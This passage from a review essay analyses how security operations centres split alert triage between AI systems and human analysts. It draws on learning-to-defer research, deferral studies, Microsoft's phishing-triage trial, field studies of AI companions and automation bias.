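All these thresholds are reliable only if p is accurate. If a detector gives a new kind of attack a probability of 0.001, the system dismisses it and no analyst sees it. The costs are also hard to set. Ndichu and colleagues treat the damage from a suppressed attack as unbounded, while a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. Taken literally, an unbounded cost would put the lower threshold at zero and send every alert to a person. They write that in practice a firm sets a tolerable rate of missed attacks, typically below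 2%, and suppresses as many alerts as that limit allows.

### Learning who errs less

The analyst in this example misses the same share of every kind of attack. Real analysts are better at some kinds than others, and a threshold on the model's confidence doesn't account for that.

Suppose a queue holds 100 logins from new countries and 100 scripts with disguised code. The model judges 90% of the logins and 70% of the scripts correctly. The analyst judges 99% of the logins correctly because she can phone the employees, but she gets only 60% of the scripts right. A system that hands over cases where the model's confidence is below 80% would give her the scripts and leave the logins to the model. The analyst and the model would then make 40 + 10 = 50 mistakes, while the model alone would make 40. If the analyst took the logins and the model kept the scripts, they would make only 1 + 30 = 31.

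Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* to deal with this problem. In their example, a model is poor at recognising a certain type of skin cancer, but the doctor working with it is even worse, so the model should decide even when it is uncertain. An older approach, rejection learning, applies a fixed penalty to every case the model passes on, like the flat 5 for a perfect analyst. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the person's loss on each case, and showed that the two methods are equivalent when that loss is constant.

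Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓₑ(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the alert, y the correct answer and m the analyst's answer. The classifier h produces the model's answer. The handover rule r equals 0 when the model decides and 1 when the analyst does. Each indicator 1{...} equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the loss counts only the mistakes of whichever of the two decided the alert. E is the average over all alerts. With the costs used above, ℓ is 1,000 for an attack the model misses and 50 for a false alarm, while ℓₑ is the same for the analyst's mistakes, plus 5 for her time.

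If all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, the best rule is to hand over when

max P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x)

In words, the analyst decides whenever she is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess.

Minimising L directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a substitute. They add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers and minimise

−log q(y | x) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer | x)

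where q is the probability that the model gives to each answer on the extended list. When the analyst judged a past case correctly, training raises the probability of both the correct answer and "defer". When she got it wrong, training raises only the correct answer. The model thus learns to classify and to hand over at the same time.

A simpler design trains the classifier first, trains a second model to predict when the person is right, and compares the two confidence scores. This solves the problem of the logins and scripts, but the classifier is still trained to fit cases that it will later hand over. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a classifier that can only separate data with a straight line. The data come from two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. If the line is fitted to all the data, it separates neither group well. Fitting it only to the smaller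 group lets it separate that group well, and the expert handles the rest.

In 200 simulated versions of this problem, joint training beat comparing confidence scores by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when the classifier ignored the cases the expert got right. The advantage was much smaller on a hate speech detection task, where, with one of the simulated experts, joint training reached 92.9% and the confidence method 92.4%. The gap widened again when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70% and the confidence method 62%.

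One test used a simulated annotator based on real people's answers to an image-labelling task. The annotator alone was 95.2% accurate, the confidence method 95.1%, and joint training 96.3%. But the jointly trained model passed 48% of the images to the annotator, compared with 21% for the confidence method. The experiment set no penalty for using the annotator's time. Mozannar and Sontag's loss allows for one, and a SOC would have to include it.

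A SOC would also struggle to find the training data. The method needs past alerts with both the analyst's decision and an independently verified answer, and most SOCs record only the decision. If the SOC treats that decision as the correct answer, the analyst appears never to make mistakes, and the trained rule sends her too many alerts. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes active learning to reduce the number of human labels needed, but its guarantees assume that some combination of classifier and handover rule makes no mistakes. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the method to several people. That would suit a SOC with tiers, but it would need both decisions and verified answers for each analyst or tier.

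### Deferral in the SOC

*A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) describes a deferral system designed for security operations. Its first component, the rejector, scores how closely a suspicious event resembles the attack types in the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier names the attack and the system responds automatically. Otherwise the event goes to a human expert, along with the reason for the handover, the classifier's probabilities and outside threat reports. An expert who still cannot decide can investigate further with the collaborator, an AI assistant that runs analyses and suggests next steps. The paper calls these three modes of work automated, augmented and collaborative.

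The rejector catches failures that confidence scores often miss, because a classifier can assign high confidence to its answer on an attack type that was not in its training data. But Tariq and colleagues train the rejector separately, without any record of the expert's decisions, so it can detect that an attack is unfamiliar to the model but not whether the expert would do any better.

The A²C experiment used the same KDD Cup 1999 data as Ziai. The classifier scored 99.5% on the five attack types it had learned and 33.4% once the test included 17 others. Deferring to a simulated expert who recognised ten of those 17 raised the score only to 35.2%, because the other seven made up over 95% of the unfamiliar attacks. Collaboration raised it to 96.2% if the expert and assistant were assumed to solve every case they discussed, and to 65.7% if they solved half. Each additional 10 points of assumed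 success adds about 6 points to the score, so the experiment shows how much collaboration could contribute if it worked, but doesn't test whether it does.

Tariq and colleagues also had GPT-4 play both the analysts and the assistant. The best pairs scored 85.7% on seven unfamiliar attacks, one of each type, with half marks for advising caution. None of the seven events was harmless, so an analyst who called everything an attack would have scored 100%.

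A²C's handover threshold stays fixed. A group that includes three of the same researchers tried to make the handover rule learn on the job. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, call their system Learning to Defer with Human Feedback (L2DHF). A set of classifiers first gives each alert one of five priorities, from normal to critical. If an analyst has already judged an identical alert, the system reuses her verdict. For the remaining alerts, a second model either accepts the priority or hands the alert to an analyst, and it learns from the reward that follows:

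| Decision | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hand over an alert with a wrong priority | 1 if the alert is really normal, 3 if low, 5 if medium, 7 if high, 9 if critical |
| Hand over an alert with the correct priority | −5 |
| Accept the priority, right or wrong | 0 |

These rewards also imply a threshold for handing an alert to a person. Let w be the probability that the classifiers have underrated a critical alert, and suppose that their priority is otherwise correct. If the alert is considered on its own, handing it over has a positive expected reward when 9w − 5(1 − w) > 0, which means w must exceed 5/14, or about 36%. An alert with a 10% chance of being an overlooked critical attack therefore stays with the software, whereas the system in the earlier cost example sends an alert to a person once that chance reaches about 0.6%. Jalalvand and colleagues did not tune the rewards and note that a SOC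 can change them. A SOC that fears missed attacks should do so, especially because accepting a wrong priority carries no penalty.

The L2DHF study simulated 12 weeks of work with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews. The alerts came from two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. One comparison system, called "learning to defer" in the paper, accepted a priority whenever at least three of four classifiers agreed on it. This rule is a fixed confidence threshold, so the study does not compare L2DHF with the joint training described above.

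| Accuracy on critical alerts | Classifiers alone | Fixed threshold | L2DHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| CICIDS2017 | 62.4% | 60.0% | 100% |

Jalalvand and colleagues report these gains as relative increases of 13–16% and 60–67%. The deferral systems' figures cover only the alerts that their handover rules processed before the analyst's time ran out. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF processed 10% of all alerts and 63% of the critical ones. The other critical alerts kept the priority that the classifiers had assigned, which was right about 62% of the time. L2DHF's accuracy over all critical alerts was therefore about 86%, still far above the fixed threshold's 60%.

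The reported 37% fall in deferrals measures L2DHF's change over time on UNSW-NB15, from 16 alerts an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. The fixed threshold handed over even fewer alerts on that dataset, though with lower accuracy. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF handed over 13 an hour throughout. Some of the decline on UNSW-NB15 may come from the training schedule. The handover model made some choices at random to explore its options, and the published formula implies that their share fell from an average of about 38% in the first 500 hours to 8% in the last 500. A random choice hands over an alert half the time, so making fewer of them would reduce deferrals even if the model learned nothing.

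In their 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues put L2DHF in their lowest evidence class. They object to its simulated feedback and its nonstandard measure of accuracy. They also say its baselines are undisclosed, but the L2DHF paper describes all three baselines. They misread "AP accuracy" as average precision, when AP stands for alert prioritisation. The measure is still hard to compare with other studies because it leaves out unprocessed alerts.

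The simulated feedback is the most serious weakness. The "analyst" always returned the dataset's correct label, which exaggerates the value of asking an analyst, as the perfect reviewer did in the cost example. A real analyst's mistake would also spread, because L2DHF stores her verdict and reuses it for every identical alert. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that several analysts review an alert before the system stores the verdict.

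### When there is too little time to review

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, modelled what happens as a SOC gains more capacity for reviews. Three detectors watch a system in which 2% of events are attacks. Together they flag 98.4% of the attacks and 14.3% of the harmless events. Analysts review a share q of the alerts, chosen at random, and the system blocks whatever they do not review. The model assumes that analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless events. The final rates of detection D and false alarms F are:

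D = 0.984 × [0.90q + (1 − q)]
F = 0.143 × [0.05q + (1 − q)]

| Share of alerts reviewed | Final detection | Final false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

When analysts review every alert, false alarms nearly disappear but more attacks get through. Detection falls from 0.984 to about 0.885 because analyst accuracy is set at 0.90 in the simulation (0.984 × 0.90 ≈ 0.885). Reviews can only release alerts that the system would otherwise block, so even perfectly accurate reviews would leave detection at 0.984. The simulation contains no data on real analysts, so its assumptions determined this result in advance.

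The result also depends on what happens to alerts that nobody reviews. Many SOCs leave them uninvestigated and do not block the activity. In that case detection is 0.984 × 0.90q, where q is the share of alerts reviewed, and it rises from about 0.11 at 12% review to 0.885 at full review. Reviewing more alerts now improves detection, even though the analysts are no more accurate than before. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that their result relies on automatic blocking working every time.

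Full review can be the better choice even though it detects fewer attacks. With the costs from the earlier example, 10,000 events cost about 68,500 when analysts review 12% of alerts and 34,400 when they review them all. Full review misses about 17 more attacks but prevents nearly 1,200 false alarms. It remains cheaper until a missed attack costs about 3,000, or 60 times as much as a false alarm.

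Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best share of alerts to review lies between none and all, but their equations do not support this. D and F both change linearly with q, so with fixed costs the cheapest option is always to review none or all of the alerts, unless those two options cost the same. A share in between can be best only if the system selects the alerts, because it can then send analysts those where a review saves the most and handle the rest automatically.

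Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first is the usual practice, but it is a poor way to choose cases. For the analyst who misses 10% of attacks, a review reduces the expected loss by 37.5 when the probability of attack, p, is 0.05, by 15 at p = 0.2 and by only 4 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.9, the expected loss is 5 if the system blocks the alert and 95 if she reviews it. If her time is short, she should start with alerts near p = 0.05, where the software's two automatic choices are almost equally bad. Aljumaily and colleagues expect that reviewing the highest-priority alerts first would generally improve on random selection. If priority means probability of attack, that order would fill her queue with alerts that the system should block without review.

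Their model also fixes the analysts' accuracy at 0.90 regardless of workload, and they leave fatigue to future work. If a longer queue makes the analyst in the cost example miss 20% of attacks instead of 10%, the upper limit of her review band falls from 0.3 to 0.18. The system should then automatically block alerts between those values instead of sending them to her.

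## Do security analysts decide better with AI help?

Under the handover rules described so far, either the software or the analyst decides an alert. In many SOC products, the analyst reads the AI's verdict on an alert and then gives her own. Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation fixed the analyst's accuracy at 90%, but in these products her accuracy can vary because the AI's verdict can influence hers. It may help her catch an attack she would have overlooked or lead her to drop a correct suspicion.

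### Why the comparison needs the AI alone

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it through error. On the same set of cases, let L_H be the error of the person alone, L_AI the error of the AI alone, and L_HAI the error of the two together. Complementarity requires

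L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI)

An analyst and an AI working together may reach an answer that neither gave at first. For example, the analyst might attribute a strange login to a business trip, while the AI classifies it as the result of a stolen password. She might then learn from logs the AI retrieves that a colleague had borrowed the account.

Many studies never measure L_AI. They only compare people who have AI help with people who don't, which tests a weaker claim. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call the weaker result human augmentation and the stronger one human-AI synergy. They describe an experiment in which people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions with 69%. A website that wanted to remove fake reviews would have done better using the AI alone, but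 without measuring the AI alone, the researchers would have seen only a 14-point improvement. When they used the same design for classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

If the person has the last word, the joint result depends on her overrides:

joint accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

A correct override replaces a wrong answer from the AI with the right one, and a wrong override does the opposite. Both are shares of all cases. With the hotel reviews, wrong overrides outnumbered correct ones by 4 in every 100 cases. With the birds, correct overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 17 in every 100. The better the AI, the harder it is for a person to improve on its results by overriding it. If an AI is right 98% of the time, an analyst who overrules only 5% of its correct verdicts introduces 4.9 errors in every 100 cases and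 can correct at most two.

### What experiments in other fields found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost no overlap in the studies.

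| Comparison | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI help improved people's performance in both sets of studies, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The 95% confidence intervals for the two negative results overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18), so the update does not show that combinations have become worse.

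The update's evidence is weaker than its size suggests. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results include the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 2024 average also depends on which years are included. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it shows no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The standard is also demanding, because the researchers identify the better performer after the experiment, while a firm has to choose one in advance.

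Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either did alone when the person was the stronger of the two (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, which may be another, simpler reason. A strong person could ignore bad advice, and a weak one could overrule good advice.

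Results also varied by task, with losses when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In the 2026 update, joint results were better where people and AI divided the work. This supports the deferral rules described earlier, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

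Alert triage is a choice among fixed options. If the pattern holds for triage, analysts should decide much better with help from an AI that outperforms them, but still worse than the AI would alone.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft on an AI agent sold by Microsoft, his employer. The agent examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious, labels each one malicious or harmless, and gives a short reason.

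Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 controls saw their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 "aware" analysts saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had marked malicious listed first. He also told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. The 59 "blind" analysts got the same order as the aware group without any mention of AI, so he could separate the effect of the sorting from that of the verdicts.

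The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing its verdict on some emails and attaching a reason it had written for a similar one. For example, a malicious email posing as Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent's verdict was correct for four malicious emails and 19 harmless ones, and wrong for one of each. Its precision and recall were both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples.

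In normal use, the agent closes emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts review only the rest. In the trial, the aware analysts judged all 25 emails, so Bono calculated what normal use would have produced. He kept the analysts' decisions on the emails the agent marked malicious and used the agent's classifications for the others. The trial's best-known result, that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, comes from this calculation.

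| Agent's precision and recall | Share of emails that are malicious | True detections per minute, relative to controls | Part of the gain from not reviewing "harmless" emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% |

Most of the gain comes from sorting the emails, and only about 17% comes from the verdicts and reasons. If the agent is always right, every email that reaches the analyst is malicious, compared with about one in 8.5 in an unsorted queue. At the same speed and accuracy as before, she would find 8.5 times as many attacks per minute. The actual gain was smaller, partly because the aware analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the controls did.

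The figure of 6.5 also comes from a scenario in which the agent makes no mistakes and so needs no reviewer. The analysts still rejected 12% of the attacks it had found. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93, while the agent alone would have scored 1.00.

The scenario with mistakes is more realistic. There the controls had an F1 score of 0.53 and the analysts with the agent 0.77, a large improvement. Bono does not report the score of the agent alone, but it follows from the 80% precision and recall that he built into the trial:

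F1 = (2 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.80

The agent alone therefore did slightly better than the analysts who checked its work. The gap of 0.03 is small for a trial of this size, so it doesn't prove that the analysts made the results worse. But the trial offers no evidence of complementarity, and its result is what we would expect from Vaccaro and colleagues' findings.

The aware analysts confirmed 88% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts and 54% of its wrong ones. Suppose the agent marks 100 emails malicious and is right about 80 of them. At those rates, the analysts would release about nine of the 20 harmless emails and about ten of the 80 attacks. The wrong releases do more damage, and the trial gave analysts four points for recognising a malicious email but one for recognising a harmless one. Under that scoring, their overrides would gain about nine points and lose about 38.

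The result is similar if the analysts review all 25 emails, which are worth 40 points in total. Based on the published averages, the controls would earn about 29 points, the aware analysts 33, and someone who copied every verdict from the agent 35.

Bono concludes that the agent made analysts more productive without reducing protection, but the evidence for the second claim is weaker. In the scenario with mistakes, recall was 4 percentage points lower with the agent after adjusting for experience, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.497). One of his research questions was whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work. Given the p-value, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of roughly 15 points to a gain of roughly 8, so the trial was too imprecise to tell.

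### What analysts did with the agent's mistakes

Bono reports in the abstract that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, but doesn't say there how they treated its "harmless" verdicts. Analysts in the control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so their answers show how often analysts would have agreed with it anyway.

| The agent's verdict | Aware analysts who gave the same answer | Controls who gave the same answer |
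|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance for malicious verdicts, but large for harmless ones. Each analyst had one attack email that was wrongly marked harmless. Of the analysts who saw that verdict, 26 of 56 (46%) missed the attack, compared with nine of 52 controls (17%).

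Bono infers that analysts should not see the emails that the agent marks harmless, because they mostly agree with the agent on those emails, so their reviews take time and add little protection. More worryingly, the same numbers could also mean that the analysts were least watchful where a miss would do the most harm. An analyst still looks at any email the agent wrongly marks malicious, but automatically closing the emails it marks harmless removes the last check on attacks it has missed.

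Reduced attention is only part of the possible explanation. The aware analysts also raised far fewer false alarms on these emails, 14% compared with the controls' 35%. They may simply have needed more evidence before they called an email malicious. A standard way to separate the two explanations is the measure d′, which is high when people flag many attacks and few harmless cases:

d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of harmless cases flagged)

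Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The controls score about 1.3 and the aware analysts about 1.2, so the two groups could tell attacks from harmless emails about equally well. The verdict mainly made the aware analysts less willing to raise an alarm. This let more attacks through, but it was reasonable for people who had just heard that 95% of "harmless" verdicts were correct and whose pay depended on speed as well as accuracy.

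Whether Bono's advice is right depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. At the trial's rates, five of every 100 emails marked harmless would be attacks. The aware analysts would catch 2.7 of the five and wrongly flag 13 harmless emails. If a missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm, as in the trial's scoring, reviewing these emails does more harm than good. Reviews start to do more good than harm at a ratio of about five to one, or somewhat higher once the analysts' time is included. In the earlier example, a missed attack costs 1,000, a false alarm 50 and a review 5, so closing the 100 emails automatically costs 5,000 and reviewing them costs about 3,500. The saving would be much smaller in live use, where 12% of email was malicious, compared with 20% in the trial.

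At those costs, the firm would do best to reverse the product's arrangement, so that it automatically removes emails marked malicious and has analysts check those marked harmless. The earlier cost example, in which an analyst misses 10% of attacks, led to the same conclusion. One trial is not enough evidence for a firm to adopt that policy, but the trial supports the current arrangement only for firms that assign a fairly low cost to a missed phishing email.

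The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, the attacks marked harmless came late in the aware analysts' queues, after the five emails marked malicious, while the controls saw them at random positions, so the order could explain some of the extra misses. The blind group had the same order and no verdicts, so its miss rate would show whether the order mattered, but Bono does not report it. Second, the planted mistakes differ from real ones. The agent had judged those emails correctly before Bono reversed the verdicts, and an attack that the agent actually misjudges may be harder for people to spot too.

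The analysts were also outsiders who judged another company's mail from screenshots and text files. A Microsoft employee might have known that a supplier never sends invoices on Fridays, or might have phoned the supposed sender. People can add most when they know something the AI does not, and the trial's design removed much of that advantage.

### A small study in which the pair did better

The user study of ContextBuddy, the assistant that learns which kinds of context to open for an alert, had a more favourable result. Singh and colleagues recruited 13 people, ten of whom knew computer networks and only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system. Each participant classified four alerts using all the available data, four using only the data ContextBuddy had selected, and four starting from its selection with the option to add or remove data. The software displayed evidence for and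 against each type of attack but did not recommend an answer.

| Condition | Accuracy | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| ContextBuddy alone | 75.0% | not applicable |
| ContextBuddy selects the data | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| Participants can change the selection | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

With ContextBuddy's selection, participants did better than they did alone and better than the software, which meets the definition of complementarity. But the evidence is slight. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but it amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 52, and seven of those came from one type of case, harmless traffic that looked like an attack. The software scored 75% by getting nine of 12 alerts right, so one more correct answer would have raised its score to 83%. Those 12 also included the four alerts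 from the third condition, whereas the participants' 86.5% came from the second condition, which did not include those four.

Singh and colleagues deliberately chose two easy alerts and two difficult ones for each condition. That is reasonable for a small experiment, but difficult alerts are far less common in a normal queue, so people in the experiment had more mistakes to correct. In routine traffic the software would probably score well above 75%, leaving a person less room to improve on it.

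The whole gain disappeared when participants had control over the selection. Fatigue may explain this, because they always did that condition last, after an hour or more of unfamiliar work. They also said it felt like having two versions of the assistant, which sometimes pointed to different answers. Experts might handle such conflicts better, but Singh and colleagues have not yet tested experts.

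### What analysts do with AI at work

Outside experiments, analysts choose when to use AI and what for. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to the chatbot GPT-4 over ten months, an average of about seven per analyst per month. All four of ContextBuddy's authors also worked on the study. Ndichu and colleagues report that 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands and 22% were about writing or editing text. One-off exchanges made up 41% of conversations, and only some of the analysts became regular users.

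Analysts in the study mostly asked GPT-4 to explain commands, scripts and log data, and made the decisions themselves, according to the summary by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. The 2026 meta-analysis associates this division of labour with better joint results. But the query logs record only what analysts asked, not whether the answers were right or whether the analysts' decisions improved.

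Hahn and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the summaries became more readable and consistent and took less effort. Writing a summary is a creation task, so this result fits the difference that the 2024 meta-analysis found between decision and creation tasks.

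The most detailed field evidence on triage comes from the SOC of a large university. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 months in which two doctoral students worked there as analysts and built an AI companion for their colleagues. Given a ticket, the companion searches the SOC's logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device's owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them, and an analyst must close every ticket.

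Six experienced analysts could use the companion during the last four months, and the researchers compared its drafts with the reports that the analysts filed on 108 tickets. Analysts reused at least part of the draft in 91% of cases. They kept the verdict in only 67% and the recommendation in 69%. The published counts give the following breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | As uncertain | As malicious |
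|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts did not accept everything the companion produced. They often knew something it could not look up. Of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as benign, 15 involved a tunnel, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. A tunnel would be suspicious in an office, but university students set them up all the time. One analyst also asked where a suspicious web address in a draft had come from and found that the companion had made it up.

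The analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them towards harmless, and did not change any of the 38 benign ones. Since most alerts are false, all of those decisions may have been right. But in the phishing trial, analysts were poor at catching attacks that an AI had marked harmless, and the university study has no independent check that would reveal such a miss. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of the companion's accuracy. Reuse shows that analysts were willing to put their names to the text, but it doesn't show that the text was correct.

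Analysts became much more willing to use the companion after the researchers changed how it presented evidence. The first version reported its search results as text, and in four weeks analysts used it for only three tickets. They didn't trust sentences that a language model could have invented, and one repeated every search by hand. The researchers then had the companion attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later tickets, and in the last four weeks they used the companion for nearly half of the SOC's tickets.

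Analysts also rewrote the companion's instructions. It followed a written prompt that set the order of the searches, when to give up on a lead and the layout of the report, and any analyst could save their own version. For the 55 tickets that used an analyst's own prompt, the median similarity between the draft and the final report was 98%. For the 38 that used the original prompt, it was 70%. Part of that difference is weak evidence about the quality of the investigation, because a draft in the analyst's preferred layout needs fewer changes. Even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50% on this measure, since they named the same machines and addresses. Analysts seldom corrected the companion in conversation, sending a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

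Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its three main users 30 to 50% of their time. The software recorded how long these analysts took with the companion, but the times for manual work are the analysts' own estimates from interviews. One analyst's median was 7.6 minutes per ticket, against an estimated 15 by hand, and another's was 9.9 minutes, against an estimated 10 to 20. The third's was 20.6 minutes, against an estimated 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. A saving is plausible, but the study cannot establish its size. The recorded times include interruptions and so overstate the work involved, while people's estimates of their own working time can be too high or too low. Analysts also chose which tickets to give to the companion, and may have picked the ones that suited it.

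Hahn and colleagues, who include two of the researchers from the university study, spent six months in a multinational company's SOC and developed AI tools with its staff. The staff there were also sceptical at first, but used the tools regularly after repeated changes. In both projects, the developers were on hand to fix whatever annoyed the analysts, which a firm that buys a finished product cannot count on.

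### What analysts will and won't delegate

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations, from analysts to heads of security, between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used large language models. They were happy to delegate incident reports and summaries of threat intelligence, which is news about attackers and their methods. Most did not want a model to make core security decisions, such as detecting attacks or analysing incidents. For triage, a majority preferred a model that assists the analyst over one that decides.

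The reason they gave most often was missing context. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft. The tunnels at the university caused the same kind of mistake. Many participants blamed their own organisations more than the models, since their security tools were poorly connected and could not supply the necessary data. If they are right, better models alone won't change their minds, though a SOC that connects its data might find delegation more attractive than these interviews suggest. Thurner and colleagues caution that the participants, who are experts in security but not in language models, may have misjudged the causes of some failures.

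The participants disagreed about how much to automate. One analyst considered automated responses too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Managers tended to stress the value of automation, while analysts tended to stress the need to check. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already let a language model handle some "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag logins to one account from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

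The line that most of them drew partly fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which combinations of people and AI did relatively well at creating text. They want people to make the final decision because they fear missed attacks, but this may protect them less than they hope. Analysts in the phishing trial had the final decision, and they overruled the agent on about one in eight of the attacks it had correctly identified. Keeping the decision with a person reduces missed attacks only if that person knows more than the AI about the case or notices its mistakes.

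Participants were aware of the second condition. They rated over-reliance the most serious of the five risks the researchers presented, ahead of invented facts and data leaks. Some said that only experts can reliably spot errors in a model's output, while others thought junior staff benefit most from it. If both are true, the analysts who gain the most speed are also the least able to check the result.

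Most participants wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. In a SOC where almost every alert is already false, that would lengthen the queue and leave less time for each check. A few participants admitted they do not always verify the model's output. Participants' reasons for over-reliance included time pressure, fatigue and long familiarity with a tool that is usually right.

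## What helps analysts notice that the AI is wrong?

An analyst with the final say can stop an AI's mistake only if she notices it. Automation bias, the habit of accepting automated judgements without enough checking even when there is evidence against them, makes her less likely to notice and leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong verdict. For example, an analyst might disconnect an accountant's laptop because the AI mistook a software update for malware. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the AI didn't flag it, such as a hacked printer that set off no alert. When the AI explicitly labels an attack harmless, the error has features of both kinds, because the analyst follows a wrong verdict and so misses the attack.

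### Why people stop checking

When attacks are rare, wrong "harmless" labels are rarer still, so analysts get almost no practice at catching them. Suppose an AI assistant sorts the 1,009 alerts from the earlier example, 9 of them real, and is right 95% of the time on both attacks and harmless alerts. It labels about 950 alerts harmless, and about one in 2,100 such labels is wrong. An analyst who reviews 50 of them a day would find a mistake about once every 42 working days. About 85% of the "malicious" labels are wrong, so she rejects some every day and learns to doubt them, while also learning to accept the "harmless" ones. She has even less reason to look at events without an alert, because only about one in 99,000 of them is an attack.

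A very reliable AI may therefore get less scrutiny than a mediocre one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

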